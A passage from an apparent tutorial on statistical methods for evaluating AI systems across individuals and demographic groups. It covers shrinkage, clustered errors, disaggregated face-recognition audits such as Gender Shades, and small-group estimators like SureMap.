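| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

With a spread of 0.4, a speaker one standard deviation above the middle has about 1.5 times the typical error rate, which is not extreme. Every row has the same number of utterances, so only the number of speakers and the differences between them change the result.

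The same thing happened with real recordings. LibriSpeech, a standard collection of people reading aloud, has two test sets, with 40 and 33 speakers. When Liu and colleagues ignored which speaker made each recording, men had significantly fewer errors than women in the first set (a ratio of 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.97) and significantly more in the second (1.34, from 1.23 to 1.46). When they added a random effect for each speaker, the intervals widened to 0.67–1.14 and 0.93–1.76, so neither difference was significant. The contradictory findings probably reflect which few dozen people happened to be in each set. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) applies speaker-level random effects to language models that accept audio.

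### Shrinkage

A mixed-effects model also gives an estimate for each subject, which lies closer to the mean than the measured score does. A simple version for accuracy is

estimate = S + w(sᵢ − S), where w = V / (V + vᵢ)

S is the average score across subjects, V is the between-subject variance, and vᵢ = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)/nᵢ is the sampling variance of this subject's score. With many records, the weight w is near 1 and the estimate stays close to the measured score, but with few records the estimate moves toward S. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

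The table uses the 21-point spread and 81% mean from the ten-user example. The last row is for an additional user with only five records.

| Records right | Measured score | Noise (standard deviation) | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 of 400 | 95% | 1.1 points | 1.00 | 95% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 4.2 points | 0.96 | 90% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 6.9 points | 0.90 | 44% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 21.9 points | 0.48 | 61% |

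The last two users have the same measured score, but bad luck could easily explain 2 of 5 and could hardly explain 20 of 50. Over many subjects, the shrunk estimates will on average be closer to the true values than the raw scores are.

The amount of shrinkage depends on the assumed distribution. A beta-binomial model, which treats true accuracies as draws from a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with the same mean and spread, gives 42% and 53% for the last two users. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a model to steady the scores of tasks with few questions. The two methods agree closely on the user with 50 records but differ by 8 points on the user with five, whose estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

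### Can shrinkage hide a badly served person?

If the user with 2 of 5 right really does have an accuracy of 40%, publishing the shrunk score of 61% hides a serious problem. The score is pulled up this far because the user supplied little data, and people may supply little data because the system fails them and they stop using it. Shrunk scores also vary less than true ones, so counting how many fall below a low threshold will usually underestimate the number of users who do.

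Statisticians face the same difficulty with hospital death rates. According to *Association Between Spending and Survival of Chronic Heart Failure*, the US government's Hospital Compare programme applied shrinkage because rates from small samples are unstable. *Ranking hospitals when performance and risk factors are correlated* reports that a main criticism of a common unshrunk measure is that it makes too little allowance for chance at hospitals with few patients. This concern is reasonable, because raw scores will make some small hospitals look worse than they are, but shrunk scores will hide poor performance at others.

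One remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the mean of a similar group. *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates of Patients* adds a term for the number of patients a hospital treats, so a small hospital's estimate shrinks toward the average for small hospitals. Model A's eight light users average 77.5%, so a light user's estimate should shrink toward that figure rather than the 81% average that includes the heavy users.

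Another approach is to drop the assumption that people cluster around one mean. None of Model A's users has an accuracy near 61%. If eight people in ten have an accuracy of 90% and the other two have 40%, someone with 2 of 5 right has about a 91% chance of being in the 40% group, and the best estimate of their accuracy is 44%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits mixtures of beta distributions, which can represent such groups, to AI systems tested with few trials. However, ten users are too few to establish that there are two groups.

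Evaluators can also publish the raw count and an interval beside the estimate. A 95% Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is 12% to 77% for 2 of 5 correct and 28% to 54% for 20 of 50. The textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for samples this small. For someone with 5 of 5 correct, it is 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook method with fewer than a few hundred data points, and few subjects supply that many.

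A model with shrinkage is better than a list of raw scores for estimating how accuracy varies across a population. But if the goal is to find people who need help, a low raw score should prompt someone to collect more records from that person, which takes little effort and can show whether the low score is real or sampling noise.

### Resampling people

An average over subjects needs an interval too, and the usual way of computing one treats every record as independent. For Model A's pooled average of 89.2% on 1,200 records, that gives a standard error of √(0.892 × 0.108 / 1,200), or 0.9 points. But the 1,200 records came from ten people, and ten other people could have given quite a different average. The clustered standard error allows for this:

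SE = (1/N) √( Σ [ nᵢ(sᵢ − P) ]² )

N is the total number of records, P is the pooled average, and the sum runs over subjects. The bracket is each subject's number of correct answers minus the number expected from P. It is about +23 for each heavy user, −25 for each of the two worst-served users, and less than 1 for everyone else. The standard error is 4.0 points, more than four times the naive figure. With only ten subjects, even this is probably somewhat too small.

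*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for language-model tests in which several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. On three such tests, the clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the naive ones.

The ordinary standard error of the average over subjects already includes the sampling noise. For Model A, it is 21.7 / √10, or 6.9 points. Since Model B scores 80% for everyone, A's 1-point lead has the same standard error, so ten users are too few to tell which model has the better average.

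The bootstrap does the same job for measures without a convenient formula, such as the 10th percentile:

1. Draw m subjects at random from the m in the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the records of each subject drawn, and count them twice if the subject comes up twice.
3. Compute the measure on these records.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

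*ObGynLongBench* (2026) follows these steps with patients. If evaluators drew records instead of subjects, every sample would contain nearly the same ten people in nearly the same proportions, so the interval would not reflect how results might differ for other people. To compare two models, evaluators should use the same draw of subjects for both.

In one simulation in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), between 5 and 50 people each supplied about 30 texts. The model's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. A 95% interval calculated without accounting for which texts came from the same person contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

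Drawing whole subjects worked much better, but with fewer than 20 people, intervals from the plain version of this bootstrap contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Some researchers use a hierarchical bootstrap, which also redraws each chosen subject's records. This counts the noise within people twice, which widens the intervals. The extra width helped with 30 texts per person but was excessive with three. For proportions, Anglin prefers a formula that adjusts for both clustering and the number of people.

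Redrawing records causes worse problems when estimating the spread itself. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally well-served groups, so the true variance between groups was zero. Their bootstrap redrew the records within each group, and its 95% intervals never contained zero in 1,000 attempts, even after they had subtracted the sampling noise once. Each redrawn score contains the original noise plus new noise from the redrawing. Subtracting about twice the usual noise raised the coverage to at least 93% in all their scenarios. When the subjects are a sample from a larger population, redrawing whole subjects avoids this added noise, because each subject keeps the same measured score.

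Taking more measurements from the same people does not increase the number of people in the sample. In *Estimation of Contact PPG-Derived Vascular Indices from Reconstructed rPPG Signals*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 37 heartbeats left for one analysis, all from four people, and declined to draw conclusions about the population from them.

In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues show how repeating cross-validation can create false confidence. They made pairs of classifiers by adding a random change to a model's weights for one and subtracting the same change for the other, so neither had a designed advantage. They then compared each pair by cross-validation with a standard t-test. When the task was to tell boys from girls by brain scans, going from one round of cross-validation to ten on the same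 children raised the share of "significant" differences by an average of 49 percentage points.

### What repeat sessions add

The noise formula assumes that a subject's records are independent, but records from the same day often are not, because a loose electrode or a bad night's sleep can affect all of them. If each person has only one session, the formula treats these one-day effects as lasting differences between people.

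A second session can separate real differences between people from sampling noise. The noise in one session is independent of the noise in the other, so the covariance between people's scores in the two sessions estimates the between-subject variance directly. In Lee and colleagues' motor-imagery data, the correlation between sessions was about 0.78 and the standard deviation across users was about 16 points, which gives a total variance of about 256 squared points. About 200 of these reflect stable differences between people, and the other 56 reflect variation within people from one session to the next, including sampling noise.

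| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between users | 200 | 14 points |
| Changes from day to day | 47 | 7 points |
| Sampling noise with 200 attempts | 9 | 3 points |

An estimate of a user's usual accuracy from one session has a typical error of √(47 + 9), or 7.5 points. Making that session four times as long would reduce the error only to 7.0, but adding a second session of the original length would reduce it to 5.3.

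Repeats can also reveal inconsistency in the answers a model has to predict. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Assessment of Prediction Techniques*, had 67 people rate five film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers in between to make earlier ratings harder to remember. Depending on the trailer, between 50% and 90% of people changed their rating at least once. No model could predict all of these ratings, however much data it had on the person. Some Amazon reviewers for whom models have low accuracy may also rate inconsistently, and only repeated ratings could show the highest accuracy a model could reach for them.

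### How many records and how many people

To measure one subject's accuracy to within ±h, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 4p(1 − p) / h²

independent records. Anglin gives more exact numbers for an interval suited to small samples.

| True accuracy | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
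| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the margin of error takes roughly three to four times as many records. With 75 reviews per person, *WILDS* can estimate a model's accuracy for a typical reviewer only to within about 10 points, but 75 reviews are enough to measure the spread across all reviewers.

For the subject average, the number of people needed is about

m = 4 × (between-subject variance + average noise) / h²

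The bracketed term is the observed variance of the scores, which a small pilot study can estimate. The Amazon review scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so estimating their mean to within ±2 points takes about 200 reviewers. Estimating the 10th percentile that precisely takes about three times as many, if the scores follow a bell curve. Estimating the standard deviation itself to within 20% takes about 50 people. With ten users, Model A's measured standard deviation of 21.7 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 15 to 40.

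If the total number of records is fixed, more people are better than more records each. Statisticians express the loss from clustering as a design effect,

1 + ρ(n − 1)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between people. Dividing the number of records by this figure gives the effective sample size. For the Amazon reviews ρ is about 0.09, so one reviewer's 75 reviews tell an evaluator as much about the average as ten reviews by ten different people. In Anglin's example, with ρ = 0.1, 90% accuracy and 400 texts in total, the margin is ±4.3 points with 10 texts per person and ±9.3 points with 50.

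At the extreme, one record per person would give the best average but no information about the spread. A reasonable compromise is several times the number of records per person at which noise and real differences contribute equally, which will keep the noise small. That number is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the between-subject variance, or about 11 for the Amazon reviews.

Requiring a minimum number of records also changes who is in the study. Koh and colleagues included only reviewers with at least 150 usable reviews, so their 10th percentile describes prolific reviewers. Performance may be worse for people with fewer reviews. A mixed-effects model can include them without treating their scores as precise. Evaluators who exclude people with few records should report how many they left out.

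## Evaluation by demographic group

Many datasets contain only one record per person, such as a passport photo or a chest X-ray. Each per-subject score would then be either 0% or 100%, which gives almost no information about the person. Evaluators can still check whether a system works less well for some groups of people by scoring each group separately, which is called disaggregated evaluation.

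*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate trial results by race, gender and age. It also cites a study by Koenecke and others in which five commercial speech recognisers had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers.

### Designing the evaluation

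A company testing a face recognition system that unlocks an office door first has to decide whose experience to measure. If the system wrongly rejects employees, they can't get to work, and if it wrongly accepts strangers, the employer may lose property. The company should also test every step that can fail. The system must detect a face before it can identify the person, so a test that uses only photos with detected faces leaves out people whose faces the system misses.

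Evaluators must choose which groups to compare. Social categories such as race and gender are often the most important, because poor performance can add to disadvantages people already have. But these categories are hard to assign. Asking people is usually best, because guessing from photos causes mistakes and imposes labels that people may reject. Observable properties such as skin tone or glasses avoid some of these problems, but are less closely tied to social disadvantage. Barocas and colleagues recommend scoring intersections, such as darker-skinned women, as well as women and darker-skinned people overall. This quickly increases the number of groups. Two sexes, five age bands and six regions make 60 groups, so a test set of 3,000 people would have an average of only 50 in each.

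The metric should reflect the harm that errors cause. When a recognition system controls an office door, false rejections and false acceptances hurt different people, so one accuracy figure isn't enough. Error rates are also easier to interpret than success rates when the system works well for every group. If it recognises 99% of women and 90% of non-binary people, the gap is 9 points, but non-binary employees get locked out ten times as often as women.

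The cheapest source of evaluation data is an existing dataset, but it may contain too few people from the groups of interest and often lacks labels for those groups. Evaluators can also gather photos from the web, use records from the system's operation, or recruit people. Recruiting is by far the most expensive option, but it lets evaluators ask participants which groups they belong to, get their consent and pay them.

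Finally, the evaluators compare the groups, which may differ in other ways that affect performance. A test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that face recognition missed more true matches for Asian people, but the time between the two photos also differed between groups and may explain the result. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such factors:

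- Test on data that resemble real use, and accept that the cause of any gap will be uncertain.
- Hold the factor constant, for example by using only photos without glasses. This can hide a gap that appears only when people wear them.
- Cover a range of values and compare like with like, if necessary with a mixed-effects model.

The third is the most conclusive, but even it fails if two factors always occur together. If everyone with glasses was in poor light, the data can't show whether the glasses or the light caused the errors.

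The amount of this work needed depends on whether the evaluation is exploratory or confirmatory. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps, so its design can be flexible. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, such as "the system rejects women more often than men", and has to account for other factors and for sampling noise. This is feasible mainly when there are few groups and few other factors. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory because confirmatory ones are difficult to design.

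### Gender Shades

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that labels faces as male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one standard face dataset and 7.4% of another, so the researchers built their own dataset from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. In April and May 2017, they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

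| Group | Share of people | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Reporting errors by gender or skin tone alone would have hidden much of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but about 21% for darker-skinned women. The sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, so sampling noise could shift their error rate by only 5 or 6 points either way, which is less than either gap.

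*Gender Shades* defines these errors as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled female that were male. The published figures are consistent with each other only if the errors are the share of women labelled male, so the paper seems to have swapped two of its measures. The conclusion is the same under either definition.

The photos from Europe tended to be sharper than those from Africa, which could have caused part of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where photo quality was consistent. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women there and nobody else. This is good evidence that photo quality doesn't explain the whole gap, though the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women. It doesn't prove that skin tone itself caused the errors, and Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face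 shape, or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, may be responsible. Barocas and colleagues add that the study did not account for age, hairstyle or glasses.

### Face recognition since 2018

According to Barocas and colleagues, a follow-up study found that *Gender Shades* had led the three companies to address the gaps. One later announced that it would stop developing face-analysis systems, and another announced that it would not sell face recognition to US police.

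The largest later tests concern a different task, deciding whether two photos show the same person. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. NIST put the number of photos at 18.27 million. Only the police mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos NIST used country of birth instead, restricted to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. Searches of an FBI mugshot database produced more false positives for African American women, according to Price's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). Some algorithms did not have this problem. The most equitable ones were also among the most accurate, so developers do not always have to choose between accuracy and small gaps between groups.

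Face recognition is now very accurate overall. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in NIST's March 2026 results, the algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed only 1.1% of true matches between border photos, at a setting meant to allow one false match in a million. But demographic groups still differ widely in their rates of false matches, where an algorithm mistakes two people for one. The algorithm gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. If different people in one group get higher scores with each other, the same threshold produces more false matches in that group.

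*Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), gives false match rates for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. The threshold was meant to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland, 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, and about 1 in a million or lower when one was from Poland and the other from Ghana. A rate averaged over random pairs from around the world therefore underestimates the risk to people compared mostly with others from their own region.

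The difference grows when police or border officers search a database. If a search consists of N separate comparisons, each with false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With 1,000 other people from the same country in the database, this is about 4% at the Polish rate and 48% at the Ghanaian rate. Not all search algorithms work this way, so NIST also tests searches directly. In results that Grother highlights, searches with photos of East Asian women wrongly returned someone about 1 time in 16, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

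Missed matches follow a different pattern from false matches. One algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose earlier photo was taken ten years before, in their early teens. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, and except among teenagers, men were easier to recognise than women. Which groups appear badly served therefore depends on whether an evaluator reports only missed matches or only false matches.

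Missed matches and false matches also have different causes. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page of current results, links missed matches mainly to poor photos, for example when the lighting is too dim for dark skin. False matches occur even with excellent photos, perhaps because the training data contained too few faces from some groups. Better cameras could therefore reduce missed matches but probably not false matches. NIST also ranks algorithms by the ratio of the highest to the lowest false match rate across 50 combinations of region, age and sex. This ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on only two of the 50 groups.

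Mistaken matches can lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the US as of March 2026. In the related task of estimating age from a photo, however, gaps between groups were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

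### Groups that nobody labelled

Sometimes the people a system fails share a characteristic that the dataset doesn't record. In medical imaging, researchers call this hidden stratification. A label such as "melanoma" covers several subtypes, and a model can miss one of them while doing well on the label as a whole.

Most melanomas are dark, but some have little or no pigment. Suppose a test set has 950 dark melanomas and 50 pale ones, and a model finds 92% of the dark ones and 40% of the pale ones. Overall, it finds 894 of 1,000, or 89.4%. If pale melanomas make up the same share of cases in women and men, the model will score about 89.4% for both groups, so reporting results by sex will not show that it misses most pale melanomas. Only a breakdown by subtype would show this, and it can't be done here because nobody recorded the subtype.

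Treatment can also lead to shortcut learning. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, which is visible on an X-ray. A model can learn to look for the tube, and it will then do well on patients who have already been treated but badly on those who still need a diagnosis.

If the test data include other information about each record, evaluators can use an algorithm to search for groups for which the model often fails. A decision tree, for example, tries many ways to split the records, such as by age or type of camera, and keeps the one that most clearly separates high error rates from low ones. It then splits each part again and may end with a group such as "over 70, photographed with camera B". Barocas and colleagues recommend such methods for exploratory evaluations.

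A tree can split only on recorded information, so it can't find pale melanomas unless the data contain a clue to them. One alternative is to ask a specialist to label subtypes in the test set, which is slow but reliable if the specialist knows which subtypes matter. Another is to have the specialist look through the model's errors for shared features. Evaluators can also group images automatically by how similarly the model represents them, then check whether any cluster has an unusually high error rate. A person still has to work out what the images in that cluster have in common.

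All of these searches can flag groups for which the model doesn't actually perform worse. If a model is 90% accurate for everyone and an evaluator checks 200 separate groups of 50 records, the worst group will typically score about 77% by chance. Evaluators should therefore search in one part of the data and measure any group they flag again in another. That second measurement can be the start of a confirmatory evaluation.

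### How much of the variation groups can explain

Group averages are informative about individuals only if people in the same group have similar scores. The law of total variance makes this exact. If s is a person's score and g is their group, then

Var(s) = Var( E[s | g] ) + E[ Var(s | g) ]

The first term on the right is the variance of the group averages, weighted by group size. The second is the average variance within groups. Dividing the first term by the total variance gives the share of individual variation that group labels capture. For Model A's ten users, this share was 29% with one grouping and zero with the other.

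Two hypothetical speech recognisers are each tested on many speakers from two equally large groups. Both have an average accuracy of 82% and a standard deviation of 10.4 points between speakers, with no sampling noise.

| | Recogniser 1 | Recogniser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each group | 72% and 92% | 81% and 83% |
| Standard deviation within each group | 3 points | 10.4 points |
| Variance between groups | 100 | 1 |
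| Variance within groups | 9 | 108 |
| Share captured by groups | 92% | 1% |

If scores within each group follow a bell curve, about one speaker in eight scores below 70% with either recogniser. With Recogniser 1, almost all of these low scorers belong to the same group, so its developers could start by collecting more speech from that group. With Recogniser 2, more than four in ten low scorers belong to the group with the higher average. Closing the 2-point gap between the group averages would help hardly anyone, so its developers would have to look for other causes, such as stammering or poor microphones.

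A gap between groups can matter even when it accounts for a small share of the total variance. Suppose 1% of users belong to a group whose average is 30 points below everyone else's, and the standard deviation within both groups is 10 points. The variance between groups is 0.01 × 0.99 × 30², or 8.9, which is only 8% of the total. The share is low because the group is small, but its members still get much worse service.

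The share of variance captured by group labels is also hard to interpret when there is only one record per person. In *Gender Shades*, the four groups capture about 10% of the variance in Microsoft's right and wrong answers, 15% for IBM and 21% for Face++, but much of the rest could be sampling noise. Perhaps IBM's product had a 35% chance of an error on any photo of any darker-skinned woman, or perhaps it failed on every photo of 35% of them and no photo of the others. The labels would capture all the variation in true accuracy if the first pattern held in all four groups, but only 15% if the second did. Finding out which pattern is closer to the truth would require several photos of each person.

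### When to report by group

Group scores are the best available when each person has one record, and they are more useful than per-subject scores when each person has only a few. Suppose accuracy averages 70%, the true standard deviation between people is 10 points, and each person supplies five records. One person's score has a standard error of about 20 points, so differences between individual scores would mostly reflect chance. The average for a group of 100 people has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point gap between two groups of that size.

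Regulators also need results by group where the law prohibits discrimination by race or sex, even if those groups explain little of the variation between individuals. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted or searched innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the regulators noted more false positives in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. A list of individual errors without information about race or neighbourhood could not have revealed that pattern.

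When each person supplies many records, evaluators should usually report both per-subject and group scores. Per-subject scores show how many people the system serves badly, and group scores show whether those people belong disproportionately to certain groups.

### Obstacles inside companies

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied why developers find such evaluations difficult. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies and interviewed the teams' managers. Seven of the teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops, where they planned an evaluation of their own product using the choices that Barocas and colleagues described.

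Most teams had no standard metric that suited the purpose. One team usually judged its text-prediction system by how often users accepted a suggestion, but a member objected that frequent use doesn't mean the system does what it should. On a fraud-detection team, the choice of metric nearly caused a fight. Those responsible for detecting fraud wanted a strict model, while the money-transfer companies that bought the system didn't want it to flag almost every client. The team gave in to the companies, and the people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion.

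Participants wanted to choose groups by talking to the people affected and to experts, but their companies usually consulted only customers and users. Many therefore relied on their own experience. They also prioritized groups for which data were easy to get, failures that might attract bad publicity, and the most valuable markets. One participant suggested British English because the team could fix its problems quickly, though its speakers are unlikely to be among the worst served.

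Privacy rules also often prevented teams from collecting the demographic information they needed, and several considered asking colleagues to volunteer theirs. One participant pointed out that this would produce data only from "people who type like us". Participants wanted their companies to provide a common list of groups, shared datasets and a budget. A common list would save work, but the groups that matter may differ between countries.

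Ten teams are too few to show how common these obstacles are, and most of them worked on language products. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about fairness, so their participants were probably more interested in the subject than most developers. Published research has a similar gap, however. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 conference papers on computer vision and language processing. Few reported separate scores for different parts of the test data, and none analysed fairness. Many research papers involve no customers or product release, so commercial pressure is probably not the only reason group evaluations are rare.

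## Estimating scores for small groups

Even a company that knows its test subjects' age, sex and ethnicity may have too few people in some groups to reliably estimate how well its system performs for them. The shortage is worst for combinations such as older Hispanic women. Evaluators can get better estimates from the same data by using the scores of related groups, or by adding many cheap automatic grades to a few expensive human ones.

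### How quickly the cells empty

Suppose a test set has one record from each of 2,000 people, and the evaluator divides them by sex (two categories), ethnic group (five) and age band (four). That makes 40 cells with an average of 50 people each, but people are rarely spread evenly across categories. The table shows one plausible distribution for the 1,000 women, and the men's is the same.

| Ethnic group | 18–34 (30%) | 35–54 (35%) | 55–74 (25%) | 75 and over (10%) |
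|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | 180 | 210 | 150 | 60 |
| B (18%) | 54 | 63 | 45 | 18 |
| C (12%) | 36 | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| D (6%) | 18 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| E (4%) | 12 | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The 40 cells average 50 people each, but 28 have fewer than 50, 20 have fewer than 25, and the smallest have four. Adding another yes-or-no attribute, such as disability, would double the number of cells and halve their average size.

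If the model is right for 8 of the 10 women in group E aged 55 to 74, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 49% to 94%. On a yes-or-no task, the model could be no better than a coin flip or it could be excellent. For the cell of 210 people, the same 80% accuracy gives an interval of 74% to 85%. Narrowing the interval to about ±5 points takes 245 people, and an evaluator recruiting at random would need about 122,500 people to get that many in the smallest cell.

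*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex have fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which hides any harm to them. If evaluators keep the groups but ignore the uncertainty, they can mistake chance results for real gaps and, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes, overlook small but real gaps in large groups.

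### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues estimate a cell's score from the attributes it shares with other cells. Data on all women, all Hispanic patients and all patients over 80 then contribute to the estimate for the six people who are all three. For cell a, with raw score Zₐ and nₐ records, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the noise variance of each raw score as σₐ² = σ²/nₐ, with one σ² for all cells.
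2. Describe each cell by a list of features φₐ. These include an indicator for each race, age band and sex, and one for the cell itself. They can also include other facts, such as how often its patients were in hospital the year before.
3. Find the coefficients θ₀ and θ that minimise

Σ (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ Σ |θⱼ|

4. Choose λ by cross-validation, and report θ₀ + θ·φₐ as the estimate for each cell.

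The last term in the formula penalizes large coefficients. With λ = 0, every cell keeps its raw score, and with a very large λ, all cells get the same score. At values in between, a cell's own coefficient moves away from zero only if that improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. A cell with six people has little weight in the sum, so its estimate comes mostly from the shared attributes. For example, if the general level is 82% and the effects are −5 points for being over 80, −3 for Hispanic patients and +1 for women, the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 is 75%.

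This works well if the effects are mostly additive. Herlihy and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They drew test sets of 5,000 from 73,988 admissions and treated the scores on all the admissions as the true scores. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true scores about as often as they should. Two simpler shrinkage methods that ignore the attributes did almost as well, so much of the gain came from shrinkage itself.

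Evaluators can also test whether group effects are additive by checking whether terms for combinations of groups improve the model's fit. Herlihy and colleagues did this for five commercial speech recognisers, using 4,282 clips from 105 Black and white speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, combinations of race and gender seemed to matter (p < 0.001). When they averaged each speaker's clips first, separate effects of race and gender were enough. Because 105 speakers may be too few to detect an additional effect of the combination, they concluded only that they had no good evidence of one.

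### SureMap

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, start from the same picture of a score as a sum of effects, but treat each effect as a draw from a bell curve:

true score = starting value + shared shift + sex effect + age effect + effect of this cell alone

Each type of effect has its own width, τ. If the width for age is large, scores can differ a lot between age bands, and if the width for single cells is zero, no combination has a special effect. With the widths fixed, the most likely true scores are

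estimate = θ + Λ(Λ + Σ)⁻¹(y − θ)

where y lists the raw scores, θ the starting values, and Σ the noise variances. Λ describes how the true scores vary together, and comes from the widths. This is the earlier shrinkage formula extended to many related groups at once.

The remaining problem is choosing the widths without knowing the true scores. SureMap uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the average squared error from the noisy data alone. For d groups with noise variances v_g, it is

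(σ²/d) Σ [ (estimate_g − y_g)² / v_g − 1 + 2 × sensitivity_g ]

where sensitivity is how far a group's estimate moves when its own raw score moves by one point. If the estimates are just the raw scores, each bracket is 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, the error from noise alone. Suppose instead that every group gets the overall mean, so sensitivity is zero. If the raw scores are typically 10 points from the mean and their noise is 12.6 points, the average bracket is about −0.4, so full shrinkage looks better than none. If they are typically 25 points away, it is about 2.9 and full shrinkage looks much worse. SureMap searches for the widths with the lowest total.

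This relies on the errors in the raw scores being roughly bell-shaped, with known variances. Khodak and colleagues found that SureMap lost its advantage over earlier methods on a measure with occasional very large errors.

SureMap can also use data from other clients of the same model. If 20 companies buy the same speech recogniser and each has only a few older women in its test set, together they may have many. Each company shares its group averages and counts, not its recordings. SureMap uses the averages and counts to set the starting values, then adjusts each company's estimates toward its own data.

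To test this, Khodak and colleagues trained a model on census data from California to predict who earns more than $50,000, and treated 50 other US states and territories as clients. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's error for the typical state was half that of the raw group averages, though two states did worse. In a speech test, the researchers clustered recordings by topic to create 20 clients, then moved half the recordings to random clusters. Errors were 2 to 3.5 times lower for all 20. Real companies' customers may differ more from one another than these clusters do, but SureMap was still the most accurate method when the recordings stayed in their topic clusters.

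Neither test covers people in the smallest groups. Khodak and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 40 records in the full data so that they would have a reliable ground truth for comparison.

### Combining human and automatic grades

Many questions put to language models have no answer key, so a person has to grade the answers. An automatic judge, usually another language model, can grade thousands of answers cheaply but may be systematically too generous. Prediction-powered inference uses a few human grades to correct for this bias.

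Suppose one group of users has 200 conversations, and the judge approves 84% of them. Human graders check a random 20 and approve 70%, while the judge approved 80% of the same 20. The judge is 10 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 84 − 10 = 74%. In general,

estimate = Ȳ + λ(F_all − F_graded)

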